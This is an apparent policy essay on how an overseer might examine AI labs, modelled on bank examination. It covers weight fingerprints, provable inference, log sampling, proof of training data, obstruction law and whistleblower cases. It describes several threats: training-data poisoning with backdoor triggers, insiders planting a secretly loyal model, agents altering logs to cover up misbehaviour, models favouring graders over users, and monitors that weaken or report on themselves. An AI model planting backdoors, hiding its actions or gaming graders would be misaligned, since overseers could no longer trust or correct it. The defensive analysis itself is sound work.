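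Fingerprints can also fail to match for innocent reasons. Labs often round a model's weights to save memory before they serve it to customers. Rounding hardly changes the model's behaviour but changes the fingerprint entirely, so the lab would have to register both versions and let the examiner repeat the rounding. Even a match identifies only the file the examiner checked, not the model running on the lab's servers.

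Servers with attested hardware have a chip that records which software they have loaded and signs a certificate that outsiders can check. If that software also checks the fingerprint of the weights when it loads them, the certificate can serve as evidence of which weights were loaded. Confidential computing uses the same hardware to keep the server's operator from reading the data being processed, and could provide the sealed environment.

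Two break-ins show how this can go wrong. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on Phala, a company that runs AI models on such hardware. Its server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, another such company, the hardware protection worked, but attackers used flaws in the software inside it to run malicious code in November 2026. Outside reviewers had noticed in August that some of that software's controls required no password, but they missed the flaws that made this dangerous. A certificate shows an examiner which code is running, but someone still has to establish that the code is safe. It also covers only the machines the examiner knows about, and it depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer.

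### A worked check with FlashProve

Provable inference replaces trust in the machine with a mathematical proof about each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry partners. The company first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint but also makes it possible to prove things about the weights without showing them. It can then prove that the committed model produced a particular response. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, points out that this would also guard against insiders who tamper with a model in use, which gives labs their own reason to want it.

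FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. The main proof in *Sable* (2026), which presents another proof system, lacks this protection. A company that used it for a secret model would give away the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

A check on a lab might go as follows, using the figures for Llama 4 Maverick that Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports:

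1. In the secure room, the lab computes the commitment from the file that the examiner has just tested, while the examiner watches. This takes about 39 minutes. The examiner leaves with a 6.5 MB commitment, which is good for about 16 million requests.
2. The lab serves the model for a month and keeps a record of every request and response.
3. The examiner picks 300 responses at random, and the lab has to prove that the committed model produced each one. One H100 gets through about 110 tokens a second, so 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each take about 47 minutes.
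4. The examiner checks the proofs. Each is about 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check, which makes 5.6 GB and 85 minutes in all.

Suppose the lab had secretly used a different model for 1% of its responses. The chance that all 300 picks miss them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the examiner would catch the lab about 95% of the time. The examiner must choose the responses after the lab has sent them, since a lab that knew the choice in advance would use the right model for those. The lab must also fix in advance the random numbers that its model uses to choose between likely words. Otherwise it could pick numbers afterwards that make the committed model appear to have written another model's answer.

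Producing a proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing the response, so a lab could not afford to prove every response. But proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to its computing bill.

Random checks are unlikely to catch a rare, targeted swap. If the lab used the other model for only one response in 100,000, the 300 randomly chosen responses would reveal it about 0.3% of the time. A government agency that feared such a swap could ask for proofs of the specific answers it had received. Only the lab has copies of the answers its own staff receive, so an examiner checking internal use would depend on the lab's records.

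Some checks require less computation. An examiner in the secure room could rerun a request on a trusted machine and compare the answers. The same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time, so auditors tend to accept a near match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a dishonest company could use this tolerance to hide messages or unreported computing, and proposes a way to demand exact matches without slowing the model down. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) suggests that the company commit to every step of a calculation and let the checker inspect a few at random. This takes far less work than a full proof but gives a weaker guarantee.

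FlashProve has several limitations. Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formally proved protocol and the working code match, so a person still has to compare them. A company can also change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding hidden instructions to a user's prompt. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to cover hidden prompts and the ordinary conditions under which companies serve models. One of Song's proofs, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, took about 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

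The check would also pass in the test case, because the insiders' model is the one the lab tested, committed to and deployed. A valid proof for each of its biased answers would confirm this.

None of these methods can show that the lab has no other model. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 GB and fits on a portable drive. Chip-hour accounts might reveal the training or heavy use of a large secret model, but not a stored copy that nobody is running. The overseer could instead require labs to register the fingerprint of every checkpoint they keep and penalise them for any they leave out. An employee who found an unregistered model would then have a specific violation to report, and the examiner could prove the concealment without having to understand the weights.

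## Examining training data and usage logs

Training data and usage logs consist mostly of text, so an examiner can read them, unlike model weights. But a lab has far more text than any team could read. Bank examiners have the same problem on a smaller scale, so they read a sample of loan files. Sampling works for them because of the kinds of faults that banks usually have.

### How examiners test a loan book

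To check whether a bank rates its commercial loans accurately, examiners choose a sample of loans and review each borrower's accounts, payment history and collateral valuation. Collateral is the property the bank can seize if the borrower stops paying. Examiners compare the loan files with records the bank didn't write, such as the county's register of claims on that property. They also trace each loan to the bank's own lists. If an overdue loan in the sample is missing from the list of overdue loans, the list may well be missing others.

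The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners, gives two ways to choose the loans. In judgmental sampling, examiners pick the ones most likely to be wrong. In one example, a bank is still recording interest as income on 100 troubled loans. The examiners test 24 of them, including all four in the riskiest groups, and find that the bank should have treated those four and one other differently. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it can't show how common they are in the other 76 loans, because the examiners chose the 24 where they most expected mistakes.

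In statistical sampling, examiners pick loans at random. If a share p of all the loans is faulty, the chance that n random loans are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence the examiners want, gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If examiners find no fault in 299 random loans, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the bank's loans have one. A sample of 299 is enough whether the bank has 10,000 loans or a million.

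If examiners find two faulty loans in a random sample of 29, they can conclude only that up to 20% of the loans could be faulty, at the same level of confidence. They then look for the cause. If the errors cluster in one part of the bank, examiners may draw a new sample from only that part. Once they have identified a weakness, the OCC expects the bank to find out how far it extends.

Sampling suits banks because most of their faults come from flawed processes that affect many loans. A loan officer who skips a check tends to skip it repeatedly, so a few hundred files will probably reveal the problem. Examiners can also read the files of all the largest loans, since a few bad ones could bankrupt the bank. They will miss a single bad loan among thousands of small ones, but the bank can survive that loss.

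Some faults in AI systems are just as common. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) gives an example from the days before the attack on Hugging Face, when many AI agents were sharing work through a message board. In nine of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had taken on work that originated with one organizing agent. Thirty runs are enough to show that this agent's influence was widespread, though the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

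### What an AI examiner would ask for

For the first stage of training, an examiner would want to know where the text came from and how the lab filtered it. Filters matter as much as sources, because a lab could change what the model learns about a person by removing every article critical of them, without adding any documents. Public descriptions of the data are a poor substitute for examining it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general and unverifiable claims about their data, especially for the later stages of training.

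Those later stages deserve the closest reading. The examiner would ask for the fine-tuning sets, the reinforcement learning tasks and the rules for scoring them. A model learns whatever the scoring rule rewards, which may not be what the rule's author intended. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership. A scoring rule is often a short program or a page of instructions to another AI model, so it's one of the few records in a lab that an examiner can read much like a contract.

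The examiner would also want change records, which show who added or edited each file and when. If tests on checkpoints point to a particular training run, the examiner can start with the files altered just before it instead of the whole collection.

Usage logs should cover the lab's own staff and agents as well as its customers. After its experience with an internal model that could work on its own for long periods, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access to the model. An overseer without access to internal logs has to trust the company's account of such episodes. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models solely from the company's own risk report, much as if a bank examiner had judged a loan book from the bank's description of it.

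### Customer privacy and volume

Bank examiners read customers' files without asking the customers. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits federal agencies' access to people's bank records, but it exempts supervisors doing their ordinary work. A law on AI examination would need a similar exemption. It would also need strict limits on passing what examiners read to the police or other agencies, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, details that loan files seldom contain.

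The overseer could reduce the intrusion by starting with internal logs, which contain fewer customers' secrets and cover the agents with the widest permissions. For customer logs, it could use software to search the records on the lab's machines and read only the conversations the software flags. Evaluators already restrict what their own staff can see. METR (2026) lets researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, and it monitors its systems for unauthorized access. It still disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

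Some privacy measures would also hide what the examiner is looking for. In the test case, software that strips names from the logs would remove the best clue to who benefits from a biased answer. Labs agree not to keep some business customers' conversations. The government agency and the company directors whom the model misleads might well have such an agreement, and the examiner would then have to ask them for their own copies.

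Agents add to the volume of logs, because one agent can work for days on a single task. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one test of AI research skills that produced almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read them all.

### How large a sample rare faults require

The OCC's formula also works for transcripts. For rare faults, it gives a sample size of roughly 3 divided by the fault's frequency. The table assumes that a person needs five minutes to read each item.

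| Share of items with the fault | Random items needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 1 in 4 million | About 12 million | 1 million hours |

A team of six reading transcripts would need about two years to find a behaviour that appears in one transcript in 100,000, and by then the lab would have replaced the model. Yet a model that answers ten million requests a day would show that behaviour 100 times a day. Transcripts differ from a loan book mainly in how much a single item can matter. A bad loan costs the bank roughly the value of the loan, but one biased answer about who should run a company could be worth more to a few insiders than all the model's honest answers.

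Even a sample with no problems would not support the most important claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that to continue safely, a developer must be able to claim that its models never tried to subvert its controls during internal use. A sample can't establish this, because the records left out could contain an attempt. The OCC likewise warns its examiners that they can't rule out a fault in a population of loans unless they test every loan.

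### Planted training documents

The figure of 250 documents in the table's last row, on poisoned training data, comes from an experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

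Suppose 250 such documents lie among a billion. A random million would contain 0.25 of them on average, so the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

To raise that to 95%, the examiner would have to draw about 12 million documents. Software could process that many and easily detect gibberish, but real saboteurs probably wouldn't write gibberish.

A random sample is much more likely to turn up planted examples in fine-tuning data than in pretraining data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and again the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so the same number of planted examples makes up a larger share. If 250 of 100,000 examples are planted, a random sample of 1,200 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and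 one person could read that sample in about two and a half weeks.

The examiner would still have to recognise the examples that teach the loyalty. The two engineers in the test case might write 250 sensible business memos that each conclude the executive's plan is best. Any single memo could be an honest assessment, so the examiner would need to see many together to notice the pattern. If the loyalty took many more than 250 examples to teach, the pattern would be easier to find.

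Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the behavior. An examiner might therefore detect a backdoor more easily in a checkpoint saved soon after the planted data went in than in the finished model.

### Targeted search and automated reading

Since random samples miss rare faults, an examiner would mostly rely on targeted search, the equivalent of judgmental sampling. Software can search every document for a name, for near-identical passages or for everything one employee contributed. In the test case, the examiner could pull out every training example that mentions a senior person at the lab and compare how the examples treat each of them. This would take minutes and cover the whole collection, but it works only if the examiner suspects the right thing. The engineers could also evade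 a name search by describing the executive's views without using the executive's name.

A targeted search can find a problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Anthropic has searched for bad behaviour in AI models and gives rough estimates of how often each behaviour arises, but it advises caution about these estimates because the searches deliberately looked for failures.

An AI model can also read the transcripts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to find models that cheated in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on cases people had already found. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

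Missed faults and false alarms both matter. Suppose 100 of 10 million transcripts contain a given fault, and the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest.

Real cases flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alarms: about 10 million ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 flagged transcripts are real cases, so people still have to check them all. At five minutes each, that takes about 840 hours, or less than a month for a team of six. The team would find about 90 cases, whereas 25,000 hours of reading transcripts at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automated reading is far better if the 90% figure is right.

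That figure is hard to trust for a fault nobody has seen before. A monitor that catches 90% of known cheating may catch none of the biased advice in the test case, because the advice looks like a reasonable opinion. The examiner could write biased answers, secretly mix them into the logs the monitor checks, and count how many it catches. This would at least measure how well the monitor detects the kinds of bias the examiner thought to include.

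Pilditch and colleagues also point out that people who use AI models to interpret transcripts have a lot of freedom in how they set up the analysis, so two teams might read the same logs and reach different conclusions. Their software links each label to the passage it came from so a reviewer can check it. An overseer should require similar links. It should also settle the monitor's instructions before seeing the results, much as the OCC forbids its examiners to change their tolerance for errors after drawing a sample.

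Labs commonly use one advanced model to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the lab in the test case used its own model to read the logs, the examiner would be relying on the secretly loyal system to report on itself. A model from another developer would be safer, but even it may become less reliable, because AISI also found in pre-release tests that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening.

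### Proving which data produced a model

All of this assumes that the lab hands over the data it really used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on a private dataset and then on the approved one. It also says that commercial concerns would probably make developers reluctant to reveal the records that would show whether they had done this.

An early proposal, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), uses a hash tree. The developer computes a fingerprint of every piece of training data and every setting, combines the fingerprints in stages until only one remains, and signs it. Changing any of the data or settings later would change the final fingerprint, so the developer can't alter its record undetected, but the record could have been false from the start. To check it, someone has to repeat at least part of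 the training.

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a cheaper check, which they call proof of training data. The lab gives the checker its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The checker then applies three tests:

1. The lab must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character scrambles both, so the lab can't easily invent a false dataset that would have led to the same model.
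2. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the checker takes a small sample of the data and looks for that improvement at the right checkpoint.
3. The checker repeats any suspicious stretch and compares the resulting weights with the lab's checkpoint, allowing for small differences between machines.

The first two tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself when run with 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues tried their methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public models with up to a billion. They could detect invented checkpoints, two runs spliced together, and runs that had skipped some of the declared data.

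Undisclosed extra data is harder to detect. The second test can't find it, because the checker doesn't know which text to try. Repeating the training does reveal it, but only if the checker picks a stretch that contains the extra data. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch, repeating that stretch produced noticeably different weights. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the checker repeats ten at random. The checker has a 97% chance of hitting at least one stretch with secret data if the lab added it to 300 of them, but only a 1% chance if the lab added it to one.

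A large addition also makes the weights change more than usual, so the checker knows where to look. A small addition may not, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance because the model produces much of it during training. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning shapes much of how today's models behave. The checker also needs the lab's confidential data and hardware that can repeat its training, so Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a sealed cluster that both sides trust.

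A full cryptographic proof would avoid some of these weaknesses, but Choi and colleagues judged it impractically slow in 2023. Even at FlashProve's lowest overhead, proving one training run would take as much computation as 72 runs.

If the insiders in the test case put their examples into the declared dataset, an honest proof of training data would succeed, because the model did come from that data. The proof would still help the examiner, who would then know that the examples were somewhere in the files.

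### Protecting the logs

Someone could also alter the logs before the examiner reads them. The engineers who run a logging system can often edit or delete its entries, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. An AI agent that works on the lab's own systems might be able to as well if its permissions are broad enough.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), who works at METR, argues that labs should treat what an agent writes as untrusted, and should secure the systems that record and display it as they would critical infrastructure. The display needs protection too, because reviewers act on what they see. Rein thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. In one case he cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes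 later. That speed depended on logs the agent had not altered.

A lab can start by preventing the people and agents whose work appears in the logs from changing them. It can also write the logs to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. Neither measure is enough if a senior insider controls the storage, so a copy of each entry should go to someone outside the lab as soon as the system creates it. To protect customers' privacy, the lab could send the overseer only a fingerprint of each hour's logs. An examiner could later check the logs against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed them.

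A fingerprint can't show that an entry was true or that the lab logged everything. To check those things, the examiner needs records from outside the lab, such as a customer's copy of a conversation or a cloud company's list of the machines that were running.

In the test case, the two engineers might have switched off logging while they prepared their examples and had an ordinary explanation ready, such as a storage fault. The examiner could check whether other teams had reported the same fault that day and who had permission to turn logging off.

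## Reading internal documents and questioning staff

An examiner who suspects that someone switched off a lab's logs has to read staff messages and ask employees what happened. A bank employee who lies to an examiner or hides documents can go to prison. No such law covers outside evaluations of AI labs, so evaluators depend on the company's honesty and its employees' willingness to talk.

### Crimes against an examination

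Most interviews in a bank examination are ordinary conversations, but examiners can also question people under oath. A witness who then knowingly lies about something important risks up to five years in prison for perjury. A witness may still refuse to answer if the truth would incriminate him, as the two engineers in the test case probably would. A colleague who merely noticed an odd training run could not refuse on that ground. The company has no right to silence, so it would have to produce its records.

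Lying to a federal official can be a crime even without an oath. Two more offences are specific to banks and similar institutions. Congress added one of them, *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023), or 18 U.S.C. § 1517, in 1990. It sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for anyone who "corruptly" obstructs a federal examination. It can cover conduct without a false statement, such as shredding a file before the examiners arrive.

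The other offence is making a false entry in a bank's books to deceive an examiner. *Bank entries, reports and transactions* (18 U.S.C. § 1005) sets a maximum penalty of 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The offence covers junior employees as well as directors, and records that no examiner has asked for yet.

Prosecutors do use these laws. The law firm K&L Gates' *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018) describes how the American subsidiary of the Dutch bank Rabobank pleaded guilty to obstructing an examination. According to the Justice Department, the subsidiary had misled the OCC about the existence of a consultant's reports on its weak controls against money laundering. It had also demoted or dismissed two employees who questioned those controls. In another case, an American bank agreed to pay more than $610 million after it capped the number of suspicious transactions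 its staff reviewed and hid this from the OCC. An AI lab could similarly limit how many of its agents' flagged actions a person checks.

The general law against lying to federal officials already covers a lab's staff when they deal with government testers. Section 1516 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to obstruct a federal audit of an organisation that receives more than $100,000 a year under government contracts. It protects private contractors who do the audit for the government, so it could cover an evaluator that a federal agency hired to check its contract with a lab. It doesn't cover METR when METR works at a lab's invitation.

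Congress could write AI versions of sections 1517 and 1005 in a few sentences. It would be harder to define a lab's "books", which should include its list of training runs, its usage logs and its records of who opened the weights.

### Papers that lawyers have seen

After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often lead the inquiry. Much of what they write is privileged, which means the company can refuse to show it to a court or an opponent. If the company shows a privileged memo to one outsider, it usually loses the right to withhold that memo from others. Most courts apply this rule even when the outsider is the government, as K&L Gates notes.

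Congress made an exception for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), quoted in Mondaq's *Dodd Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, a bank can share privileged information with a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. It can therefore show an examiner its lawyer's warning about a product without having to give that warning to customers suing over the product.

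Whether examiners can demand privileged papers is still disputed. The banking agencies say they can, because the law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, argues that only an explicit statement from Congress can override the privilege, and that no examination statute contains one. Firms that advise banks have an interest in this view, but the Federal Reserve has acknowledged that the courts would have to decide. In practice, a bank under continuous supervision has strong reasons to hand the papers over. A new statute for AI could avoid the dispute by specifying whether the overseer may demand privileged papers.

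No such exception protects a lab that shares papers with a private evaluator. If a lab gave METR its lawyer's memo on an incident, people suing over the incident could argue that the lab had given up the privilege. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't solve this, because it binds METR and not the court, so even a lab that wanted to be open would have a reason to withhold the memo.

Attorney-client privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An evaluator can still ask an engineer why logging stopped, even if the engineer has already explained it to the company's lawyer.

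### Protection for staff who report

If nobody wrote a scheme down, an examiner's best source may be an employee who noticed something odd. *Depository institution employee protection remedy* (12 U.S.C. § 1831j) forbids insured banks to dismiss or penalise employees for giving information to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. The information may concern a possible violation of any law, but it may also concern gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no law was broken.

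A dismissed employee has two years to sue, and a court can order the bank to pay damages and reinstate the employee. The employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The bank must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. People who deliberately took part in the wrongdoing get no protection. In the test case, a similar law would protect the colleague but not the two engineers.

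California's SB 53 gives comparable protection to AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but only if they concern a catastrophic danger, such as one that could kill more than 50 people, or a breach of the act itself. The colleague in the test case might not be covered, since she could be an ordinary engineer, and her report might not qualify, since a model that favours an executive may not threaten anyone's life. California's general whistleblower law would help her only if she reasonably believed that someone had broken the law.

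### JPMorgan and the London Whale

The OCC had these powers when JPMorgan Chase lost heavily on derivatives in 2012. A Senate subcommittee collected about 90,000 documents on the losses and published a 300-page report in March 2013. The losses came from the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, took such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale. In the first three months of 2012, the nominal size of the office's derivatives portfolio tripled to $157 billion.

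The examiners were entitled to every trading record, risk report and email in that office, but according to the Senate report they saw little of what mattered. The bank's routine reports gave no separate figures for the portfolio. In January 2012 managers told the OCC that they planned to shrink the portfolio, but then expanded it. Some of the office's regular reports stopped arriving in February and March, and the OCC was slow to notice. At one point the bank also stopped sending the OCC daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank, because the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought the agency was getting too much information.

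Meanwhile the traders had begun to value their positions more generously than usual, which hid more than $400 million of losses by mid-March. The subcommittee worked this out from internal records and recorded phone calls, which the OCC could have demanded at the time.

The OCC also failed to follow up on information it already had. In 2010 it had told the office to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office objected strongly, and the examiners did not check whether she had complied. In early 2012 the bank's reports showed that the office had exceeded a limit on its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. They also showed that a new formula had then cut the estimate by about half. The examiners did not ask why. When newspapers wrote about the Whale in April, the OCC asked the bank for an explanation, accepted its reassurances and treated the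 matter as closed. On May 10 the bank announced that it had lost about $2 billion.

An overseer of AI labs could guard against some of these mistakes with little effort. It could keep a list of every document a lab owes it and call the lab the day one is late. When a lab changes how it measures a risk, the overseer could require it to report the old measure alongside the new one for several months. Otherwise, a lab could raise the threshold at which its monitoring software sounds an alarm and then report fewer alarms even though its models were no safer.

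The case also shows why examiners should collect documents early instead of relying on what people say later. In 2013 prosecutors charged two of Iksil's former colleagues with hiding the losses and planned to use him as a witness. They dropped the charges in 2017, partly because they decided they could no longer rely on his testimony.

### What to request from an AI lab

Before an examination begins, bank examiners usually send the bank a list of the documents they want. An examiner at an AI lab should ask mainly for existing documents, since a summary written for the examiner contains only what its author wants the examiner to know. Six kinds of documents would show most of what insiders knew and did.

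| Document | What it can prove about insiders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted risk reports, with earlier drafts | Whether someone removed or softened a finding before publication, and who asked for the change | The authors may not have known of the problem |
| Safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use) | Which facts the lab relied on and who vouched for each one | A false claim may be an honest mistake |
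| Launch decisions | Who approved a release, which test results they had seen and which conditions they waived | People may have made the real decision in an unrecorded conversation |
| Dissenting memos | That a particular manager received a warning on a particular date | Staff who fear for their jobs may never write one |
| Access records for weights | Which account copied, changed or loaded a checkpoint, and when | They identify an account, which someone else may have used |
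| Board papers and minutes | What executives told the directors and what they left out | Minutes are often brief, and executives help to prepare the papers |

These documents are most useful when read together. Suppose a launch decision lists safety tests that finished on March 3, but the access records show that an engineer saved a new version of the model on March 5. If the lab released the later version, the listed tests were run on an earlier one. The examiner could then ask what changed, questioning both the engineer and the executive who told the board that testing was complete. If both say it was a routine correction, the examiner can look for the message in which someone reported the fault.

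If the engineers did all their work before the tests, the dates would look normal, and the access records would show two authorised people using a checkpoint they had good reason to use. The examiner would have to compare each session with the purpose the engineers gave for it, and careful engineers would make sure the two matched.

Transluce has permission to read OpenAI's safety case documents, but the published terms of its pilot don't mention launch decisions, board papers or records of access to model weights.

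### METR's questions to Anthropic

METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report is one of the best-documented uses of these methods at an AI lab. Anthropic had argued in the report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low and described how it had checked Anthropic's claims.

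Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft critique by one of its internal teams. METR then asked the company to confirm or correct each item on a checklist of assumptions. For example, Anthropic had to state whether it had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and whether it knew of any reason the model's written reasoning might mislead a reader.

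In one answer, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, but it would probably have gone uncorrected if METR had accepted the first answer, as the OCC accepted JPMorgan's explanation in April 2012.

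METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't directly verify some of the figures it received, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

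METR asked Anthropic to let staff read the completed checklist. This is a good idea because an engineer who knows that an answer is false can object. But an engineer who has read the official answers can no longer give a fully independent account, so an examiner should interview staff before circulating the answers. The examiner should also choose whom to interview, because a guilty insider might volunteer to learn what the examiner suspects, while a nervous colleague might stay silent.

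METR has cautioned that its process would not work against a company trying to game it. The process relied on Anthropic's good faith, and none of the bank examination offences applied to its answers. METR asked whether any employee had made a whistleblowing report about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. A company could truthfully give that answer if nothing was wrong or if its staff were afraid to report anything.

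### OpenAI's attestation rule

If outside assessors base a finding on a conversation with OpenAI's staff, OpenAI requires either independent proof or an attestation. An attestation is a formal statement by the company that the finding is true.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and an assessor shouldn't publish a serious accusation because of one casual remark. But it gives the company some control over the evidence against it. If an engineer tells an assessor that a manager ignored her warning, OpenAI can decline to confirm this, and the assessor then has to find the warning in writing. If she gave it in person, there may be no written record. A bank examiner can treat a statement like hers as evidence, give the bank a chance to respond and decide whom to believe.

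Attestation would be more useful if the lab instead required a named officer to sign its answers to the assessor, as a bank's chief financial officer signs its call report. Even if the guilty executive signed, there would be a record of who had vouched for the false statement.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The rule matters less if employees are afraid to talk. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the newspaper's sources said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact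 for it.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it had not.

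OpenAI denies punishing the three researchers for their views. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details. METR declined to comment.

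The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish without exposing private or confidential matters, and the researchers may have followed the rules as they understood them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while the work was going on. They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

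The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. No public evidence links the dismissals to the limits OpenAI set on evaluators' access in November.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate before they answer an assessor's question. A law like section 1831j would let the three take their case to court. If they could show that protected reports contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. But a law that copied the section unchanged would not have helped Korbak, because the section protects people who talk to federal agencies and METR is a private organisation. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who talk to private organisations like METR.

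### What a contract can supply

A lab and an evaluator can agree on many terms of access without Congress. The lab can promise access to existing documents, interviews without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and a deadline for each answer. It can agree to preserve records as soon as the evaluator asks. It can give staff written rules on what they may share, which would have removed some of the doubt at OpenAI. It can put a promise not to retaliate into its employment contracts, so that employees could sue if it broke the promise.

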